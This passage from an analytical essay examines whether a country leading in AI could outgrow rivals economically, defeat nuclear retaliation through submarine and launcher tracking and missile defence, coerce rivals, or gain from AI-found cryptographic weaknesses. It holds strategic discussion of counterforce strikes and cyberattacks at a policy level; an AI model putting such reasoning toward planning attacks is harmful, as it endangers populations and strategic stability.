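Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower might adopt only once the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

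| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium | Under 1% | 15% |

When medium-strength denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by about one year if the technology was self-reinforcing and five years if it was not. Acting sooner helped, and strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases if the follower began early enough.

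Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the design of the test. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, but λx can be as high as 0.50, so denial rarely turns it negative. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs. It is reasonable to conclude that slowing investment works better against a lead that depends on investment, but the exact percentages mean little.

The follower has to deny chips to the leader, which can be difficult in practice. China has few ways to do this because the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply chain. The United States would have many more if China took the lead.

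### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

Sytsma's model leaves out trade in goods and services, which can spread a lead or strengthen it. Tom Davidson considers the effects of trade in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone.

When countries all grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson argues that AI and robots able to do all mental and physical work would end this stability. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy expanded. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect this acceleration.

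Davidson illustrates the argument with a formula in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output: Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 3% a year, while everyone else together starts with 40% and a growth rate of 2%. The leader's output is 1.5 times everyone else's at first, six times after 30 years and 51 times after 33. A few months later the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only until output nears some physical limit.

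The same argument applies to a lead measured in time. If two countries are on the same growth path and one is 50% larger, the larger one is about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead becomes seven doublings, or a 128-fold gap in output. As with a lead in AI capability, the ratio would shrink again if growth later slowed.

Trade makes it harder for a leading economy to pull away. If the United States has 25% of world output and stops trading, the countries that produce the other 75% can trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind. Davidson suggests that the United States could reach that share by repeating Britain's rise from 1% to 8% of world output between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying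 it by eight gives 8 to 3, or about 72% of world output. The comparison is weak because Britain started from a tiny share and took four centuries.

An alliance could more plausibly pass 50%. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%, so losing any one member would put the bloc below half.

A leading bloc would also lose output if it stopped trading with the rest of the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, because no country can make everything it needs. If output were doubling every year, the leader would recover in under two years, and it could reduce the loss by separating gradually.

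Davidson gives more weight to the objection that technology will spread. American AI might supply excellent engineering, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are elsewhere. American companies would earn more by selling AI services to German manufacturers, for example, than by withholding them, and the manufacturers would then build the new robots in Germany. The American government would have to ban many such sales to keep its lead, at a cost to its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made a determined effort to stop technology from spreading, but is unsure whether any country would.

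Kokotajlo thinks a country with a long enough lead in AI wouldn't need to make that effort. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, he points out that people take apart and copy foreign products at human speed. If the leader were advancing 100 times as fast as normal, each product would be obsolete before anyone else could make it. Davidson replies that the copiers would have AI too, so copying should speed up along with inventing.

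Kokotajlo and Davidson traced much of their disagreement to how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo expects that AI six months behind would be far too weak to keep up during an intelligence explosion. Davidson agrees this is plausible, but expects the followers' AI to catch up once software improvements run out, perhaps with many years of factory building still to come. In Sytsma's model, they disagree about how long λx would stay positive. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if factories can multiply within months, because the leader could then own most of the world's industry before the followers' AI caught up.

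Davidson applies the same test to a single company. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI matches human workers, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. Davidson later thought the company's chances were better, because the nine months would come after an intelligence explosion, when its AI would be much more capable. Even so, Davidson thought the company would probably not overtake the rest of the world.

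Even a country that outgrew everyone else could lose its lead when its growth reached physical limits. To stay ahead, it would need something followers couldn't copy, and Davidson proposes the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share permanently. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything, because it would need a large advantage from arriving first.

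### Why better AI may not bring a larger economy

In Good Authority's podcast interview *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technological leadership depends more on how widely a country can spread new technology through its economy than on whether it has the best inventions. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's many mechanical engineers, who put machine tools to use across dozens of industries. Japan later took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

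Ding's argument concerns ρ, the effect of better technology on its use. If ρ is small, a country can have the best AI models and still have only a modest economic lead. A country with slightly worse models could even be ahead in deployment if it had more people who knew how to apply them. But a country that was unusually good at spreading AI could gain an economic lead through use, and that lead would compound if β was high enough.

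The historical cases may understate ρ for advanced AI, because they all involve technologies that people had to install and learn to use. An AI system that could redesign a factory's software and train its staff would do some of the work that the United States once needed mechanical engineers to do. It couldn't as easily replace the factory's machines or persuade its owners to reorganise.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan also expects adoption to be slow, with the economic effects taking decades. The two computer scientists distinguish between inventing a method, such as large language models, building products with it, such as AI code editors, early adoption, and the much longer process in which people and organisations adapt. A high test score doesn't show that a product is useful, and a company may still have to change how it works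 to use a product that is.

In Sytsma's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think ρ is low and λx is unlikely to stay strongly positive. But Narayanan also expects AI to need practical experience to improve further, which implies a higher β. If AI can learn some jobs only by doing them, whoever deploys it most widely will learn the most.

Slow adoption is also compatible with some concentration of power. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor think it is normal for a new technology to create winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. They disagree with Davidson and Kokotajlo about whether such a monopoly could outgrow the world before competitors and governments respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* rejects the idea that a technology's logic alone can predict its effects on society. That is a fair criticism of a model with fixed parameters, because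 a government that saw itself falling behind would probably change its trade and investment policies long before the gap reached a hundredfold.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest a strongly positive λx, because followers' lag behind the best AI models has shown no clear trend since 2023. The falling price of older capabilities also helps followers' businesses adopt AI, which makes λz more negative. Both observations come from a period when people still did much of the research, and λx could rise as AI takes over more of it.

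There is less evidence about β. Meta can offer its AI to billions of people through its apps, yet its Muse Wonder model is well behind Anthropic's best, so a large user base has evidently not been enough to put a developer in front. However, developers may learn little from casual conversations, and records of AI agents completing long paid tasks could be much more valuable. If so, β will rise as businesses give agents more of that work.

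## Whether AI could defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation

A country whose economy had outgrown all others would still have to fear any rival that could destroy its cities. To remove that fear, it would need a *counterforce strike*, an attack to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, and probably a defence against any weapons the strike missed. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make both affordable by the mid-2030s.

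Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. They argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained it in more detail to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026).

The worry that technology could defeat a rival's nuclear retaliation is older than modern AI. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret American study from 1983, which found that under generous assumptions a new missile, the MX, might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) warned that weapons were becoming more accurate and sensors sharper while arms control was reducing the number of targets an attacker had to hit. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk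 of Nuclear War?* (2018), Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040.

### Why the strike must be almost perfect

Suppose a rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one, which allows about one failure in 1,900 attempts.

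The table shows the chance that no launcher survives, for arsenals of different sizes.

| Launchers | 99% chance of destroying each | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |

These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. In practice many would fail together, because they would rely on the same satellites, software and guesses about how the rival hides its weapons. In an extreme case, the plan works perfectly 99 times out of 100, and the other time the rival sees the attack coming and keeps all 200 launchers. Two launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from 13% to 99%, leaving a 1% chance of full-scale nuclear war.

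Shared failures therefore make complete success more likely and failure much worse. They are also harder to estimate, because an attacker can test-fire a missile 50 times to learn how often it misses but can't test for a hiding method it doesn't know about.

How close to perfect the strike must be also depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. Winter-Levy describes a long disagreement over whether an imperfect strike is worth anything. Most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the other 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long assumed that such a strike has some value, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could raise the loss from two cities to twenty.

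Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

### Silos and launch on warning

Silos are the easiest weapons to find, because satellites photographed them during construction and they can't move. Destroying one takes almost a direct hit, which modern guidance makes achievable. But the silo may be empty by the time the attacker's warhead arrives, if the country under attack has a policy of *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, without waiting for the first explosion. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which leaves time to respond.

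Pimpale thinks an attacker could remove most of that time. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. AI might delay them further by finding flaws in warning-system software, so that operators distrusted what they saw. But Pimpale considers this the part of the plan that depends least on AI, because the missiles and submarines largely exist. An attacker would still have to prepare for months across several armed services, then move many submarines close to the rival's coast without alerting it.

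Winter-Levy agrees that hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command network, but expects it to delay retaliation rather than prevent it. Nuclear states use several separate networks with different software, and parts of them may not be digital. An intruder would need lasting access, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a war. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, so knowing where they are is of little help.

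Killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the main reason an attacker can't prevent retaliation by destroying a rival's missile silos. But from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and at first had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the Americans had laid underwater microphones. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that scholars have underrated these successes, and that retaliatory forces have been far more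 vulnerable than most analysts admit.

Submarines then became much quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

Pimpale expects an attacker to search for nuclear-armed submarines with large numbers of radar and laser satellites, then follow them with underwater drones. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, examines each of these methods in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025).

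Radar hardly penetrates seawater, but a moving submarine can disturb the surface above it. *Synthetic aperture radar*, which combines echoes from a moving satellite into a sharp image, can sometimes detect the disturbance, even at night and through clouds. But in Chinese simulations that Stefanick cites, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect them without raising many false alarms.

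False alarms matter because the ocean is so large and submarines are so rare. If a detector searched 10 million square kilometres of ocean in one-kilometre squares and wrongly flagged one square in 100,000, it would raise 100 false alarms on every pass, compared with perhaps ten real detections. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off by combining different sensors, but according to Stefanick, neural networks also do worse when the signal is weak relative to background noise.

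Lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, can detect a submarine that isn't moving. Pimpale says it can reach 200 metres below the surface, which is within the normal range of operating depths. But clouds block it, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that the attacker can wait for a clear day. This helps if all the submarines are in one place. If they were in five areas far apart, each with a 30% chance of clear skies, all five would be clear at once on only about one day a year. Lidar also can't penetrate sea ice, and any object about ten metres across could look like a submarine.

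Underwater drones could follow a submarine once an attacker had found it. AI would make them better at navigating on their own, but Stefanick thinks the number needed depends mainly on how far they can communicate without giving themselves away. He assumes a generous ten kilometres. To always have another drone close enough to take over, the attacker would need one in every 100 square kilometres, or 100,000 drones across 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Many more would be in transit or under repair. A leader with automated factories might be able to build that many, but probably not in secret.

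Stefanick also works through an example in which ten crewed American attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters. The example assumes that the searchers already know which fifth of the area each target is in, that they detect anything within ten kilometres, and that nobody interferes. They need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any particular target, and their chance of finding all five in that time is 77%. After 60 days it is about 10%. If AI increased search capacity a hundredfold, the 180 days would fall to just under two, but the attacker would still have to keep track of each submarine until it had found the last one.

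China and Russia keep their missile submarines near home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors can protect them. American submarines spread out across tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. China would therefore have to search a much larger area to find American submarines than the United States would to find Chinese or Russian ones, but the American search would take place in more dangerous waters.

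Stefanick concludes that submarines will remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years. He assumes that both sides' technology will improve in parallel, which would not hold if one side had a large lead in AI. The Pentagon cleared his paper for publication in February 2024, so its discussion of AI is also out of date. But clouds, background noise and the size of the ocean would limit even a very advanced attacker. Pimpale accepts that an attacker would need several methods working together, which might take two to four years to build.

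Pimpale also mentions a speculative way around these limits, which is to detect the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor gives off. No shield can stop these particles, but present detectors are far too large to search an ocean with. An unproven quantum effect might make much smaller detectors possible. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would find such a method, but there's no evidence yet that the physics allows it.

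### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. The United States has none, so a Chinese attacker would not have to find and destroy any. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in known garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them. In a crisis they disperse onto roads and hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting.

A truck is much easier to see than a submarine. Pimpale notes that commercial radar satellites can already image moving vehicles of that size, and that the United States plans to start launching a military network for tracking them in 2028. AI would mainly help by sorting through the images. Winter-Levy thinks AI is well suited to this, since governments already collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine.

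The attacker has to know where each missile truck is when the weapon arrives, not just when a satellite detects it. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck could travel 30 kilometres during a half-hour missile flight. If it could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Doubling its speed would quadruple that area. Roads and mountains limit where the truck can go, but the attacker still needs either constant tracking or enough warheads to cover many possible locations.

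Thomas MacDonald's work on tracking mobile missiles, which both sides of the debate cite, describes several cheap ways to interrupt the tracking. Wire mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque cloth on top of the mesh blocks cameras. Dummy launchers use up the attacker's time and warheads. Pimpale thinks a rival could deploy these measures within months, whereas the attacker needs years to build its satellites.

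The attacker could respond by detecting exhaust fumes, and the rival could then seal the tunnels or use electric trucks. Pimpale points out that by this stage the rival would have an expensive, fixed network of shelters instead of cheap trucks on ordinary roads. That might be worth it to keep a working deterrent.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence would let an attacker succeed without destroying every launcher. Suppose again that the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and that its defences stop 90% of the warheads from any that survive. If each launcher carries one warhead, the chance that no warhead gets through rises from 13% without defences to 82%. If each carries four, the chance is about 50%.

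Present defences are far weaker than that. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 96%. The whole stock would then cover only 11 warheads, with a 63% chance of stopping all of them, whereas one surviving submarine could fire dozens.

Building more interceptors has always looked like a losing strategy because of the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the rival spends, so the rival can always restore its deterrent by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender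 would spend only ten cents for every dollar, and the rival could no longer restore its deterrent that way.

The example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor's price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even a tenfold fall is uncertain. At two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three.

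The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive largely because of the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. This argument is good for specialised electronics but weaker for concrete, fuel and welding. In Pimpale's longer study, AI and better management reduce the price of an American long-range interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, but its silo still costs about $21 million. The combined cost falls less than fourfold unless several interceptors share a site.

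The simple ratio also holds only if one interceptor stops one missile. Missiles can carry several warheads and many decoys, and interceptors miss. If the defender had to fire two $100,000 interceptors at each of ten objects, stopping a $1 million missile would cost $2 million.

Defences in space could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile soon after launch, before it releases them. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half of it for launches. This assumes that launch prices fall to $100 a kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600, launching the interceptors would cost $160 billion. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The two figures describe different systems, but they differ so much that estimates of the price of missile defence are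 clearly still guesses.

A defence based in orbit also needs many interceptors for each missile, because most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, and stopping ten fired from the same place might take 100,000. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, every extra missile in the salvo would cost the defender another $2 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, gives a lower figure of over 1,600 interceptors for a single North Korean missile, and many times more for a modern missile that climbs faster. Even 1,600 would cost $320 million at Pimpale's prices. The cost-exchange ratio would therefore still favour a rival whose submarine fires all its missiles from one spot. Mobile launchers are easier for orbiting interceptors to handle, because each carries only one missile.

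Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and attack a coastal city.

### The nuclear taboo

Better accuracy could weaken a moral restraint on nuclear strikes as well as a technical one. Cold War missiles were often so inaccurate that they needed warheads of hundreds of kilotons to destroy a silo. Pimpale cites Lieber and Press's finding that some shorter-range missiles land within about 50 metres of their target, close enough to destroy a silo with a five-kiloton warhead. Smaller warheads would kill fewer people and produce less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a future strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and thinks leaders would find that easier to contemplate.

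The estimate is probably too low for a whole arsenal. A 1986 study of an attack on American silos estimated that fallout alone would kill 2.2 million to 14.9 million people, and that blast and fire from attacks on bomber bases would kill another 4.2 million to 6.7 million. Smaller warheads would reduce these numbers, but bomber bases tend to be closer to cities than silos are. An attacker with an incomplete picture would also be tempted to use more or larger warheads to be safe.

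Leaders would also have to consider the danger to their own population. When Eisenhower rejected a preventive war, the Soviet Union could do comparatively little damage to the United States. A leader today would be risking their own cities on an untried plan. Commenters on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* point out that governments differ in how much this risk would restrain them. A government that cared little for its citizens, or no longer needed their labour, could be willing to attack with a smaller military advantage.

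### Why an attacker might never be confident enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that a rival only has to leave the attacker in doubt, which is much cheaper than making its weapons impossible to find. Playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker creates a false target. Driving a truck faster or covering a road with netting requires no advanced technology. A rival could therefore protect its weapons without matching the attacker's AI.

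AI would help the rival too. It could find and fix flaws in command networks and process data from the sensors that protect submarines near home. Stefanick thinks such sensors will improve faster than an attacker's, because a country can collect years of data in its own waters and repair its equipment easily. AI can also produce convincing false signals, and Lalwani cites Geist's argument that military deception could cancel out much of what AI adds to surveillance.

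The attacker could test its satellites on its own submarines and check whether a rival's trucks appeared where its software predicted, but it could never rehearse an attack on every part of the rival's forces at once. Its malware would have to work the first time on networks it knew only from espionage, and a simulation would include only the defences the attacker already knew about. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and would risk the country on the answer.

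This is a serious obstacle even for a superintelligence, because the rival holds the missing information. But the obstacle might shrink over time. Leaders would trust an AI system more if, for three years, its tracking had proved correct each time a submarine returned to port, and more still if it had already been right about many other things that seemed impossible to know.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast intelligence explosion could change their conclusion, depending on whether the leader turns better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Even then, they expect armed forces to need time to test new systems and change their plans.

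### How long the rival would have

Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to build the necessary systems after gaining a large enough AI lead. In most recent estimates, followers are only four to ten months behind. If that gap held, a follower such as China would have AI as good as the attacker's original system long before the attacker finished building its satellites and interceptors, and could use that AI to design countermeasures.

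The leader's AI would have improved in the meantime, and Pimpale argues that it could respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent another. This is plausible for software, but less so when the attacker needs a new satellite network and the rival needs only cloth and wire. With submarines, slow construction would instead hurt the rival. Pimpale expects a new design to take at least five to seven years even with very advanced AI, so a rival whose submarines suddenly became visible couldn't replace them in time. It would have to hide them with decoys, keep them in protected waters or rely on other weapons.

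To respond, the rival also has to notice the danger. Thousands of interceptors in orbit would be obvious, but Winter-Levy points out that a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence might leave no visible trace. The leading state could suddenly find mobile missile launchers in images it had been collecting for years. This is the most worrying route to defeating retaliation because it needs little construction and gives the rival no reason to react. On its own, though, it would probably expose the launchers but not submarines.

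The danger differs greatly between rivals. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but little AI of its own, so its deterrent might only give it more time, which it couldn't use well. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it would have an 82% chance of destroying all of them in an arsenal of 20, compared with 13% in an arsenal of 200.

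### How fear alone could make war more likely

A rival that waits for proof that its weapons are vulnerable may be too late to protect them, so it has to act on what it believes the leader might soon be able to do. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy would depend at least as much on what adversaries thought it could do as on what it could actually do.

The simplest response is to build more weapons. If the attacker still had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 200 launchers to 400 would cut its chance of destroying them all from 13% to 2%. Lieber and Press also expected countries to keep several different kinds of nuclear forces, in case an enemy found a way to defeat one of them. But the leading country may see this as a threat and build more weapons or interceptors in turn. China protested when the United States placed a missile defence system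 called THAAD in South Korea. The system had an obvious purpose against North Korea, but China feared it might also help to distinguish real Chinese warheads from decoys.

Other responses make accidents more likely. A country that doubts its missiles will survive may decide to launch them at the first warning. It may give more officers the authority to fire, in case its leaders die or lose contact with them. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. With less time to decide, or with standing orders to launch, such an error could start a nuclear war.

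Fear of falling behind could also lead a country to trust AI too early. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take in adding AI to their nuclear systems. A lagging country that overestimated the leader's AI might hand the analysis of attack warnings to software it hadn't tested properly, because it believed human analysts would be too slow.

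Pimpale places the technology for a disarming strike in the mid-2030s, but a country that expects to be vulnerable by then has reason to change its forces years earlier. It might also try to disrupt the leading country's AI projects while it still can.

A treaty could limit interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing power that armed forces use for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, arguing that only the follower would gain. But the leader also has an interest in restraint, because a frightened rival that kept its missiles ready to launch within minutes could destroy the leader's cities by mistake. The leader would face that risk throughout the years it took to build a defence.

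## What a leader could force on rivals that can still retaliate

The leader couldn't safely invade the follower or overthrow its government if the follower could still destroy several of the leader's cities after any attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons put an upper limit on coercion in this way, because a state can respond to pressure over its territory or its regime's survival with moves that make nuclear war more likely. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

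The threat of retaliation is hard to believe when the losses are smaller, since no government would knowingly sacrifice its own cities over a hacked ministry or a lost export market. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a state can threaten a risk of war when it can't plausibly threaten war itself. It might put its forces on alert or send warships into disputed waters, knowing that events could escalate beyond its control.

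Suppose the follower would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values in a nuclear war, and 5 by giving way in some dispute. Starting a war over the dispute would make no sense. But an alert with a 0.3% chance of leading to war has an expected loss of 3, which is less than the loss from giving way. The follower can justify a risk of up to 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The leader makes the same calculation, so the side that will run the greater risk wins. If both sides have the same amount to gain and lose, an economy ten times as large doesn't help the leader. Partial missile defences would help, because a leader that halved its own losses from a war could run twice the risk over the same dispute.

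The leader's best reply is to take what it wants in small steps, an approach often called salami tactics. Schelling compared this to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single move seems worth punishing. In the example above, twenty losses of 5 units add up to 100. The follower would accept a 10% risk of war to avoid losing all 100 at once, but only a 0.5% risk to avoid each small loss, so if it judges every step separately it may end up losing all 100. Between 2013 and 2016, China turned reefs in the South China Sea into about 13 square kilometres of artificial land, some of it with military runways. The United States objected but never considered any single addition worth a war.

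The usual defence is to choose a line that both sides can recognise and make it hard for yourself to back down once it is crossed. The American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but as Schelling wrote of what the soldiers could do, "Bluntly, they can die". No president could have let the matter drop after their deaths. Such a line is harder to draw against an AI leader, because many of the leader's steps would be invisible. Unlike an invasion, the theft of cabinet papers may go unnoticed by a follower for years.

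### Breaking into a rival's networks

A leader that alone could break into almost any network would learn its rivals' military plans and negotiating positions, steal their designs and sabotage their factories. It would find it harder to make demands, because proving that it could shut down a rival's power grid would mean revealing something about how, and the rival would then know what to fix. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

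AI could make such threats more credible if it found new flaws faster than the follower could repair old ones, because the leader could reveal one flaw and still have many others to exploit. The follower could disconnect its most important systems, repair software with its own AI, or hack the leader in return. A leader with a more automated economy might have more to lose if the two sides hacked each other. The leader would also have to stay out of nuclear command networks, where an intrusion could start a war.

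AI companies already restrict who gets the strongest hacking tools. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful of these capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If the companies are right, the ability to attack will soon be widespread, and only the newest techniques will stay exclusive.

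### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Breaking encryption would be even more valuable than finding ordinary software flaws, because the same few methods protect banks, ministries and armies all over the world. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by late 2026 the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking and code-making agency, that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking some of these methods. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

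Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

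It is hard to tell how large an advantage this is. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Anthropic has published other cryptographic work, which gives some idea of what its models can do. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

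A government that kept to itself a working attack on its rivals' encryption could read their new messages until they changed the encryption, and could still read old messages it had intercepted after that. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). A country with a large archive of intercepted traffic would therefore gain even from a flaw that everyone fixed the following week.

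However, a government that exploits such a flaw for long has to leave its own banks and hospitals exposed, because it can't warn them without warning its rivals too. The United States chose to give a warning, and on December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own moves in the first half of 2027.

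The government also asked the companies to pause this research, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two companies separately discovered such weaknesses, which supports the argument.

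This supports the claim only up to a point, since both companies are American and have similar resources. If they found the weaknesses in the summer of 2026, and Chinese developers were four to ten months behind in this kind of mathematics too, those developers would find them between late 2026 and mid-2027. That is about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption. Secrecy could therefore give defenders useful time, or give an attacker a few months to read encrypted data, but it is unlikely to give one country a lasting monopoly.

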